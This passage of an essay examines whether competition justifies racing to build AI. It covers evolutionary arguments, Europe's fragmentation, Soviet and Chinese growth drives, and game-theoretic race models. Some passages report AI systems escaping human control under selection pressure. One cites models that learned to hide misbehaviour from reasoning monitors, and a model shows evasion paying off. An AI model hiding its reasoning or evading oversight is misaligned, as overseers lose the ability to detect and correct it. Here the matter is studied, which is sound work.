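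Assadi gives two reasons why competition may seem weaker today than it was for most of history. Average income is far above what people need to survive, so societies can tolerate some inefficient choices. Technology also changes so quickly that institutions suited to one period don't have time to take over before the next period begins. He mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. He warns that both conditions could end. If growth reaches a limit, population may catch up with income, and if invention stalls, selection will have time to work again.

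Selection among whole societies should be weakest when technology is changing fastest, which is also when race arguments are most common. This is a problem for people who use selection as a reason to hurry. A sudden military lead would be an exception, but a country that hurries because it fears one is relying on the Hobbesian argument rather than on selection.

### What might be lost, and how selection could end

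In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom asked what unrestrained competition would do to minds that could copy and edit themselves like software. Those that spent everything on work and on making more copies would gradually outnumber those that spent part of their resources on art, play and friendship. Bostrom also considered a future in which efficient systems do all the work and economic output might be enormous, but nobody is conscious to enjoy it.

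His proposed remedy is a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The argument for one is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

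Scott Alexander brought the worry to a wider audience with "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), named after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. In one example, a lake has a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699. If the rest follow him, they all earn nothing again. In Alexander's general pattern, some competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead, the others have to match them, and everyone ends up in the same relative position but worse off.

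Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers had held this process back, but that technology would weaken all of them. He hoped for a superintelligent "Gardener" that would protect human values from competition. The name recalls Huxley, whose gardener was society itself. Alexander's remedy has the same drawback as ending the state of nature by conquest, because every rival has a reason to do it first.

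Assadi is less attached to any one remedy. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and considers what could prevent it. A world government could ban unwanted practices that help in competition. States could instead coordinate without a common ruler. He cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, relying on one another to notice cheating. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore more efficient neighbours, as the Andamanese once did.

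If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, its probability is at least the chance of no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong coordination given that, and by the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. For example, chances of 70, 60 and 80 per cent would give about 34 per cent, before any allowance for human extinction. Assadi doesn't offer his own figures, but he argues that a person needs to be very confident in at least one safeguard to dismiss the possibility.

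AGI might intensify competition, or it might let a civilisation keep its chosen values indefinitely, because AI systems need not age and people could reset them if their goals drifted. Assadi also warns that a world government could become a lasting tyranny. He leaves open how bad a future shaped by evolution would be, and notes that evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which still contains much that is good.

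### The same premise, opposite advice

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) welcomes the process that Bostrom and Alexander fear. The movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first posted as Beff Jezos. In its early texts, the movement describes civilisation as part of a physical tendency for matter to organise itself to capture and use more energy. It urges people to embrace that tendency and professes no special loyalty to biological life. Marc Andreessen, an investor who shares much of this outlook, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "societies, like sharks, grow or die".

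Many accelerationists give ordinary reasons for faster growth, such as cures for disease and distrust of central control, that don't depend on selection. The argument from nature is weaker. Growth wouldn't need anyone's help if it were inevitable, and if it does need help, people can decide how much to give. A physical tendency toward greater energy use also doesn't show that people should use more energy, just as the survival of lichens in Huxley's cooling climate wouldn't show that people should become like them.

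Hendrycks begins with the same premise about competition and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Different users will want different agents, developers will build new systems from old ones, and the more successful designs will spread. Users will adopt agents that are useful or only appear useful, and they may keep an agent because switching it off would be too disruptive. An agent told never to break the law will have fewer options than one told not to get caught.

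Hendrycks calls the behaviour of AI systems "selfish" when they spread at the expense of other systems or of people, even without malice or awareness. AI generations could also pass in minutes. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive who lets an AI draft emails, then gives it access to the company's bank accounts, and later gives it open-ended goals. Although nobody in the story wants to hand the economy over to machines, the executive sees more cautious companies falling behind and loosens the controls further.

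Hendrycks also answers people who would welcome that outcome. He names the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, and accuses many such thinkers of confusing evolution with progress. Even if the goal were to fill the universe with intelligence, he argues, each year of delay would lose at most a few galaxies. That is a tiny loss compared with the risk that rushing ruins the whole project. The same reply applies to accelerationists who measure success on a cosmic scale.

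### Breeding or natural selection?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but deny that we can infer from this what kind of AI will result. Dog breeding satisfies them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfish animals in the wild, where nobody chooses which ones breed. People decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so domestication is the better comparison.

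Competition between companies does not necessarily change this. Airlines have competed for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and crashes ruin reputations. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that its builders understand it less well, but they reply that breeders also succeeded for centuries without knowing anything about DNA.

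They also grant that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might want AI for killing. This matters for race arguments because AI developers may be the breeders, but they also compete with each other, and a careful developer can lose customers or funding to a careless one. Competition will improve safety if buyers and regulators reward it, as happened with aircraft. But if they reward speed and cannot see the risks, developers may deliberately breed dangerous systems through a series of commercial decisions.

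A related disagreement concerns what human selectors can see. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic rather than domineering. But a sycophantic system pleases its users whether or not it serves them well, which is close to the false usefulness that Hendrycks describes. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to a purely Darwinian account, but training could reward concealment even if the AI had no selfish motive to begin with. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under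 strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

When Hendrycks's paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised it for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model. Lo and Zhao have since built one. In their model, some AI systems use resources to help people, while others put everything into copying themselves and so spread faster in normal times. However, systems that share the same software and computers can all fail together, and people then choose which to restore. Helping people slows a lineage's growth every year, but it saves the lineage after a disaster if people favour the helpful systems. Selection can then favour some helpfulness, even though no AI in the model reasons about human welfare.

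The insurance is no longer advantageous if people are too poor at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves. Lo and Zhao find a threshold for each, and crossing either one eliminates the helpful behaviour. Even when helpful behaviour persists, selection may favour too little of it for humans to survive. Very strong penalties can also backfire by making evasion more advantageous than compliance.

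These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they clarify what the two sides disagree about. Breeding can work as long as people judge AI systems accurately and those systems still need people. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning it reproduced and competed without human control. Accurate judgement also costs money. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who skip the work of evaluating AI still share the benefits when others do it, so selection can favour those who skip it. A developer in a hurry is likewise tempted to skip careful testing, since its rivals would benefit from the testing without being delayed by it.

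## Has rivalry between states made technology and economies advance?

People who believe that rivalry drives progress often point to Europe. In 1500 it contained hundreds of more or less independent states, which were frequently at war. Over the following centuries it overtook China, which had a single government for most of that time. The *fragmentation thesis* is historians' name for the idea that Europe advanced because it was divided. If the thesis is right, a race between countries could leave even the losers better off, since they would share in the better technology it produced.

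### Hume's neighbours and Kant's trees

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), wrote that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He thought it obvious that such neighbours would try to outdo one another, but he put more weight on how small states limit the power of rulers and the authority of famous thinkers. In a small country everyone soon hears of an act of oppression, while the ruler of a large one can crush a distant province before the others know about it. Likewise, a doctrine that is fashionable in one country can be rejected in the next. The French favoured Descartes's physics until critics in other nations found its weak points, and Newton's theory was examined most severely outside England.

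Hobbes, for example, could keep writing because no single government controlled both England and France. He fled England for Paris in 1640, wrote *Leviathan* there, offended the exiled English royalists with it, and returned to England.

Hume contrasted Europe with China, where he believed that one language, one law and the prestige of Confucius had discouraged people from questioning what their ancestors accepted. He knew little about Chinese scholarship, which had plenty of disputes, and he overstated the contrast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can work without an arms race as long as books and people can cross borders. A government that keeps its research secret and turns away foreign scientists to stay ahead gives up much of the benefit Hume described.

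Hume also thought that learning needs security, because law produces security, security produces curiosity, and curiosity produces knowledge. In a later essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, he argued that emulation among rival nations keeps industry alive in all of them, and that hardly any country needs to fear its neighbours' improvements. His exception was the Dutch, who had little land and few products, and lived by transporting and brokering other people's goods. This is nearly the opposite of a race argument, because on his view a neighbour's progress is usually beneficial.

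Immanuel Kant argued in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that without rivalry, people would live as peacefully as sheep and their talents would lie unused. He observed that people want company but also want everything their own way, and that the resulting friction rouses them from laziness. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight and tall because each has to reach past the others for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

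Kant's trees, however, stand for citizens competing under a common law. When he turned to states, which had no such law, he wrote that arming and constant readiness for war "stunt the full development of human nature", and that rulers had no money for schools because they had already committed it to future wars. The one advantage he saw in their rivalry was that it gave ambitious rulers a selfish reason to allow some freedom, since a state that neglected its culture, or restricted its citizens so much that trade suffered, would lose power to the others. Kant wanted states to keep their rivalry but put it under a league with common laws. He admitted that humanity's vitality might "fall asleep" under such a league, though he thought the alternative much worse.

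### Hoffman's gunpowder tournament

One difficulty for the fragmentation thesis is that other parts of the world also had rival states. Indian rulers fought one another constantly in the eighteenth century but did not take the lead in making guns. The economic historian Philip Hoffman starts from this problem in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). Gunpowder came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. Hoffman argues that their dominance came from a particular kind of competition, which he models as a tournament, rather than from competition in general.

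In the model, two rulers decide whether to pay the fixed cost of setting up an army and the taxes to support it. If both do, each chooses how much to spend on fighting for a prize such as territory, trade or glory. Armies learn by doing. The more the rulers spend on fighting with guns, the more chances there are to discover a better gun or a better way of using one, and the enemy can copy whatever works. The technology therefore improves with the two sides' total spending.

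A simple contest shows what this learning costs. Suppose that each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, one ruler spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to gain

V × x/(x + y) − x

He gains by spending more until another pound of spending adds only a pound to his expected prize, which happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. Two equal rivals therefore each spend a quarter of the prize (x = y = V/4), which *Strategically equivalent contests* gives as the standard result for two players.

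If the prize is a province worth £100 million, each ruler spends £25 million for an even chance of winning it, which gives him an expected gain of £25 million. If they had tossed a coin instead, each could have expected £50 million. The contest uses up half the province's value without changing either ruler's chances. Yet neither ruler benefits from cutting his spending alone. If one cuts his to £15 million, he wins only 37.5 per cent of the time and his expected gain falls to £22.5 million. The waste grows with the number of rivals. With n equal contestants, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten of them use up 90 per cent. In laboratory versions of the game, people usually spend considerably more than these calculated amounts.

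The learning might still be worth more than the waste. John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon, for example, led to a machine that could bore accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But most of what an army learns is about fighting. Anyone who wants to justify a contest by its by-products has to show that they are worth more than half the prize, and should also compare them with what the same money could have achieved if spent directly on steam engines.

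In the model, a long tournament also requires rivals who are fairly evenly matched. Suppose that the same fighting strength costs one ruler twice as much as the other. If they fight, the weaker ruler wins a third of the time and expects a net gain of only a ninth of the prize, before paying the fixed cost of having an army. If the fixed cost exceeds that gain, he stays out, the stronger ruler takes the prize unopposed, and neither learns anything.

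Hoffman uses this to explain why the rest of Eurasia fell behind. China seldom had a neighbour of its own size, and its most dangerous enemies were mounted nomads, against whom early guns were little use. Japan improved its firearms quickly during its sixteenth-century civil wars but lost interest once unification ended the fighting. India also had wars, but its rulers struggled to raise taxes. An EH.net review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, calls the argument about China "quite convincing". Chinese taxes were low, defence against the nomads left less for the navy, and investment in gunpowder weapons was too unsteady to keep up with Europe's.

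In Hoffman's account, rivalry between rulers advanced gunpowder weapons, but only where rulers fought often, taxed heavily, relied on guns, and could easily copy their enemies' improvements. Kings enjoyed the glory, while their subjects paid the taxes and made up most of the dead. Hoffman also traces colonialism and the slave trade to Europe's lead in these weapons, so the rivalry did the most harm to people who had taken no part in it.

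### Two centuries of borrowed machines

It is easy to pick historical examples that support or contradict the thesis. Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests it with much more data, covering the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They examined whether countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states, since evenly matched states are more likely to challenge one another.

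To measure the spread of power, they used each state's average share of six things: world population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If s is a state's share and n the number of states, then

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)]

This measure is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. It mostly stayed between about 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries.

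On average, the use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent a year. Milner and Solstad estimate that when concentration is one standard deviation lower (0.24 rather than 0.28), the rate is 5.6 per cent. After twenty years, a country would have about 2.3 times as many telephones per person as it started with at the slower rate, and about 3 times as many at the faster one. The estimated effect is larger than that of a comparable change in democracy, civil war or war between states.

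The study's 82,567 observations contain fewer than two hundred distinct values of concentration, because concentration is the same for every country in a given year. The evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, so Milner and Solstad repeated the test with one worldwide average for each of 188 years. The relationship held, and concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Still, concentration changes slowly and its largest spikes came after major wars, so much of the evidence comes from a handful of long swings. The relationship also held when they allowed for the Cold War and for the five years after each world war.

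Technology might also change the balance of power, rather than the other way round. Milner and Solstad found that past changes in the concentration of power help to predict changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Economists call this Granger causality, which is weaker than ordinary causality because a third factor could affect the balance of power first and technology a few years later. A further check is more persuasive. If countries adopt technology to make themselves harder to coerce, the effect should be stronger for technologies that help with that. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, the effect grew by about a fifth.

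Their explanation is that some groups within a country oppose new technology. Canal owners dislike railways, and landowners may dislike how factories affect wages and politics. These groups lobby the government to keep the technology out, and they often succeed when there is no foreign threat. A foreign threat makes it more dangerous to be behind, so the government has more reason to overrule these groups, and some of the opponents may become more willing to accept the technology.

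Their example is Sweden, where parliament had debated state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century and rejected it every time. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Count Adolf Eugene von Rosen twice obtained royal permission to build railways with private money, and failed both times. Military writers had been discussing the use of trains to carry troops for twenty years, but the Crimean War made the argument urgent. It broke out in October 1853, a few weeks before parliament met. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. By the early 1870s they took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

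Fear led Sweden to adopt a proven technology, and the country benefited. Other countries had been running trains for decades, and a railway cut Swedish freight rates by more than half. The case is typical of Milner and Solstad's study, which measures adoption rather than invention. For the twenty technologies in their main sample, they found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. Their evidence is therefore a good reason to think that rivalry helps technologies spread, but it does not support the claim that rivalry makes people invent them sooner. For AI, this supports the diffusion marathon that RAND described more than it supports a sprint to AGI.

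### Weapons before the industrial age

Weapons are the obvious place to look for evidence that rivalry speeds up invention. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, to track military technology over nearly 10,000 years. Their sample covers 373 societies, from independent villages to empires, in 35 regions worldwide. They recorded whether each society used each of 46 technologies, such as particular metals, bows, armour, war animals and fortifications, and combined the results into one score. They then tested what predicted a region's score a century later.

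One theory they tested says that technology grows in proportion both to the number of people who might invent something and to the technology those people already have:

dT/dt = kNT

T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world, and k is a constant. The population that counts is the whole world's because a good idea can travel. Turchin and colleagues compared this theory with several others:

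| Possible influence | Measure | Effect on later military technology |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Estimates for each century | Clear |
| Connection to other regions | Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | Clear |
| Earlier breakthroughs | Arrival of iron and of cavalry | Clear |
| Cultural similarity | Relatedness of languages | Clear |
| Farming | Crop yield per hectare | Small, and absent in some checks |
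| Size of the state | Population, territory, largest settlement, levels of hierarchy | None detectable |
| Sophistication of the state | Government, infrastructure, information systems, money | None detectable |

World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, iron and cavalry, and crop yields account for more than 70 per cent of the variation in military technology. After controlling for these factors, larger and better organised states did not go on to have better weapons, even though a large state can pay for siege engines and has more people to invent them. A state's own resources seem to have mattered less than whether new ideas could reach it.

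Nomads on the Eurasian steppe learned to fight from horseback with powerful bows, and the farming societies to their south had to respond with armour, crossbows, better walls and horsemen of their own. Turchin and colleagues describe this as an "existential pressure" to keep up. Over centuries, it worked much as Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition would predict. But the nomads did not gain a lasting lead, because the people they threatened adopted cavalry too.

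The study doesn't test the fragmentation thesis directly. It doesn't measure how many rivals a state had or how often it fought them, and its hundred-year steps are far too coarse to show whether a particular ruler gained anything by hurrying. The data also can't always distinguish a society that adopted a weapon from one whose conquerors brought it. They do suggest that military technology was mostly the product of a connected world, in which any single state contributed little and borrowed a lot.

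### What division cost Europe

In "Unified China and Divided Europe" (2018), the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that Europe was divided and China unified because they faced different threats. China's worst threat came from the northern steppe, and a single state with its capital near the frontier could concentrate its army there. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, and no single capital could deal with them all. In their account, outside threats, which are supposed to produce rivalry between states, led to one very large state in China.

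Unity had advantages. The provinces of an empire don't need armies to protect them from each other, so Chinese governments could keep taxes low, and in peacetime the population grew faster than Europe's. European states taxed their people more heavily, spent much of the money guarding against their neighbours, and also fought wars with them. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, through hunger and disease as well as battle.

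Unity also allowed disasters to spread. When an empire's defences failed, as China's did against the Mongols in the thirteenth century and the Manchus in the seventeenth, the damage could reach every province. The Mongols also devastated Hungary and parts of Poland in 1241 but never reached France or England. According to Ko, Koyama and Sng, China's population therefore grew faster than Europe's in good times and suffered worse setbacks in bad ones.

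If this is right, one benefit of having many states is that a catastrophe or a foolish ruler could stop progress in one country while others carried on. This benefit doesn't depend on the states racing each other. A race can even weaken it, because states that fear being left behind may all copy the leader's riskiest project at once and be exposed to the same mistake.

### Too much competition

Economists have better data on firms than on empires. In "Competition and Innovation" (2005), Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later inventors cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower where competition was weakest or most intense.

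They explain this hump by distinguishing industries in which firms are level from those in which one is ahead. Two level firms that compete fiercely earn very little, so each has a strong reason to innovate and get ahead of the other. A firm that is behind gains little by catching up, because it would then face the same fierce competition, so it may not try. When competition is weak, firms tend to stay level, and a little more competition leads them to innovate more. When competition is strong, leaders pull ahead sooner, more industries have a follower with little reason to catch up, and innovation falls.

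The result may depend on the setting. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American data and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose, with no initial increase. States also differ from firms in that they can't get away from a threatening rival the way a discouraged firm can leave a market. Even so, Aghion and colleagues' reasoning is close to Hoffman's, in that rivals must be closely matched for effort to seem worthwhile. Aghion and colleagues' evidence rules out the claim that more competition always means more invention, and a government that wants to intensify a race would need some idea of whether it has already passed the point where more competition reduces innovation.

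### Growth by command

Most of the evidence so far concerns unplanned pressure, but some governments have used a rival's lead to justify forcing their economies to grow.

Joseph Stalin made the argument directly to a conference of Soviet industrial managers on 4 February 1931. Some people had asked whether industrialisation could go more slowly. Stalin answered that those who fall behind get beaten, and listed the peoples who had beaten old Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese. He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Milner and Solstad quote this passage as an example of leaders linking technology to foreign threats.

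The first Soviet five-year plan, begun in 1928, gave priority to heavy industry. From late 1929 the government forced peasants onto collective farms so that it could take their grain to feed the new industrial towns and sell some abroad to pay for machinery. Steel production rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to 6 million in 1932, well short of the plan's target of 10 million, and reached about 18 million in 1940. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost about half its livestock. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed between five and a half and nine million people. It was worst in Ukraine and in Kazakhstan, where more than a third of the Kazakhs died.

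Germany invaded in June 1941, ten years and four months after the speech. Stalin's defenders emphasise this timing because the new factories supplied the tanks that helped to defeat Hitler. The Soviet Union probably did need heavy industry to survive, but that doesn't show that it needed collectivisation, which caused most of the deaths. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen, who thinks well of Soviet planning in other respects, estimates that the country could have industrialised almost as fast if it had left peasants on their own farms and let them sell their crops. Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues are harsher in "Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?" (2013). They calculate that Stalin's policies made people worse off between 1928 and 1940 by the equivalent of 24 per cent of their consumption, compared with a continuation of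 tsarist trends, and that productivity generally stayed below those trends. They do find gains after 1940.

Both estimates depend on guesses about how Russia might otherwise have developed, but that is still the right comparison to make. Stalin avoided it in his speech by offering only two possibilities, his own pace or defeat. Fear of invasion also can't explain everything he did in its name, such as having a large part of the army's senior command shot in 1937 and 1938.

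Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward had less to do with survival. In November 1957, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was promising to overtake the United States in fifteen years, Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in steel in the same time. Britain was not about to invade China, but Mao wanted to show that socialism was winning, and he thought a great nation had a duty to be in front. In 1956 he had said that China would deserve to lose its place on the planet if it could not overtake the United States within fifty or sixty years.

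In 1958 the Chinese government merged farms into huge communes and ordered the country to double its steel production in a single year, to 10.7 million tonnes. Tens of millions of people built small furnaces and melted down scrap, including cooking pots and tools. That autumn much of the harvest rotted because the people needed to gather it were making steel. At the end of the year the government announced it had beaten the target, but about 3 million tonnes of the metal were useless.

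Local officials also competed with one another to report record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite, and the government took its share of the grain based on these inflated reports. Grain production fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 144 million in 1960. Estimates of the deaths from famine between 1959 and 1961 run from 15 million to 45 million, and many are close to 30 million. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared conclude in "The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine" (2015) that even after the poor harvest of 1959 the country had enough food to prevent mass starvation. The state took too much food from the countryside, and because it set its demands in advance, it could not respond when harvests fell short.

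The economy did not gain from this. According to official figures, output fell by more than a quarter in 1961 and steel production by more than half. China passed Britain in steel in the mid-1970s, a few years after Mao's deadline and while British production was falling. It is hard to name anything China would have lost by passing Britain even later.

Western governments also raced for economic growth. In *The Hegemony of Growth* (2016), the historian Matthias Schmelzer describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich Western countries, set a target in November 1961 to raise its members' combined output by 50 per cent between 1960 and 1970, or 4.1 per cent a year. Soviet output seemed to be growing faster than theirs, and Khrushchev boasted about it. Ministers worried that they would lose influence, which they proposed to measure by growth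 rates, because newly independent countries would copy whichever system appeared to be ahead.

The OECD could not force its members to meet the growth target. They compared statistics, reviewed one another's policies and spent more on education and research, partly because the OECD's economists had begun to treat such spending as investment. Their economies grew by nearly 5 per cent a year, comfortably beating the target. It is doubtful how much the target contributed, since Japan and much of Western Europe had grown about as fast in the 1950s without one. By the end of the decade, some of the OECD's own officials were worried about pollution and questioned the purpose of growth.

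All three growth drives began with a rival who seemed to be ahead, but two ended in famine and one in a dispute about pollution. Whether people could refuse mattered much more than the size of the threat. China killed far more people trying to catch up with Britain than the Soviet Union did preparing for an invasion. Soviet and Chinese peasants could not keep their grain, and officials who reported bad news risked their careers or their lives, so the leaders went on demanding more long after the policy had failed. In 1962 Britain adopted a growth target of 4 per cent a year, and the government cut taxes to reach it. Imports soared, and by the autumn of 1964 the country was heading for a record balance-of-payments deficit. Voters chose a different government that October.

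## When is racing the rational choice?

A contest can leave every competitor worse off even though none has made a mistake. Hoffman's rulers used up half the value of a province by fighting over it, but neither could gain by cutting only his own spending. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps tell when competitors are really stuck like this and when they only think they are.

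The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both betrayed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same structure to describe the view they reject. Two countries each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2.

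In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whether the rival holds (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both countries therefore race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both held. Even a country that is certain its rival will hold has a reason to race. The Seistan memorandum omits the possibility that neither country builds a railway, but if the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the rational choice even with that possibility included.

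### Adding a disaster that both sides share

These payoffs leave out the chance that the technology harms everyone, including the winner. Suppose that racing can cause a disaster that costs each side 10, whichever side causes it. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the right choice changes with the risk:

| Payoff to each side | No disaster | 5% risk if anyone races | 15% risk if anyone races | 15% if one races, 40% if both do |
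|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Lone racer** | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Lone holder** | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

A 5 per cent risk has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which reduces every payoff except the one for mutual restraint. Racing is still better whether the rival holds back (3.5 against 3) or races (1.5 against −0.5), so this is still a prisoner's dilemma.

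At 15 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5. A lone racer gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding. But if the rival races, racing is still better (0.5 against −1.5), so each side wants to do whatever the other does. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold and one where both race, and both sides prefer the first.

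What a country should do in a stag hunt depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. If that probability is q, the expected payoffs are

hold: 3(1 − q) − 1.5q = 3 − 4.5q

race: 2.5(1 − q) + 0.5q = 2.5 − 2q

Racing is the better choice when 2.5q is greater than 0.5, or when q, the probability that the rival races, is above 0.2. This is awkward for opponents of racing, since few governments are 80 per cent sure that a rival will hold back.

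In the last column, the risk rises to 40 per cent if both race, so each gets 2 − 4 = −2. A country that holds while its rival races gets −1.5, which is slightly better. Holding is now the right choice whatever the rival does.

If the rival holds back, racing gains 1 before counting the disaster, so it is a mistake if the risk of disaster is above 10 per cent. If the rival races, racing gains 2 on the same basis, so it is a mistake only if joining in adds more than 20 percentage points to the risk. Even a very dangerous technology therefore does not justify holding back alone unless one's own racing would make it considerably more dangerous.

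### Where the dilemma ends

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for the first comparison. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm of a disaster, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If the rival is holding, a country should hold too when the chance of disaster is greater than

W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

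The harm of losing to the rival doesn't appear in this formula, because a country cannot lose to a rival that isn't racing. Warnings about Chinese domination therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but they can make mutual restraint much harder to achieve. If the lone holder in the 15 per cent example starts with −5 instead of 0, racing becomes the better choice once q is above about 0.07 rather than 0.2.

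One commenter objected that some people might value winning as much as they fear disaster, perhaps because the victory would decide how people use the resources of the reachable universe. In that case, W equals D and the threshold is 50 per cent. The commenter added that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may believe that delay would mean their own death.

Speed only improves the odds of winning, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take this into account. In their model, coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. Two countries that develop AGI at the same pace have equal chances, but a careful country facing a fast one comes first only with probability x. If either speeds up, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

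(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. The left side is the improvement in the odds multiplied by the value of coming first, so this is the same test of Δp × D against C that any race argument has to pass. For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the careful country still wins 30 per cent of the time. Speeding up alone gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and a shared cost above 1.6 makes mutual restraint stable.

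Rivals who meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating later. AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues modeled AGI as arriving at random in any round, and found that restraint is easier to sustain if arrival is unlikely in each round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. By this reasoning, an agreement could hold for years but come under the most strain when AGI looked close. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

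Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing their original payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because AGI may not bring domination. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would have benefits of its own. Without that increase, a country whose rival held back would get 3 whether or not it raced, so it would lose nothing by racing. They understate their own case in one respect, because they subtract the risk of disaster only when both countries race, although a lone racer could also cause a disaster.

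### When the rival is already racing

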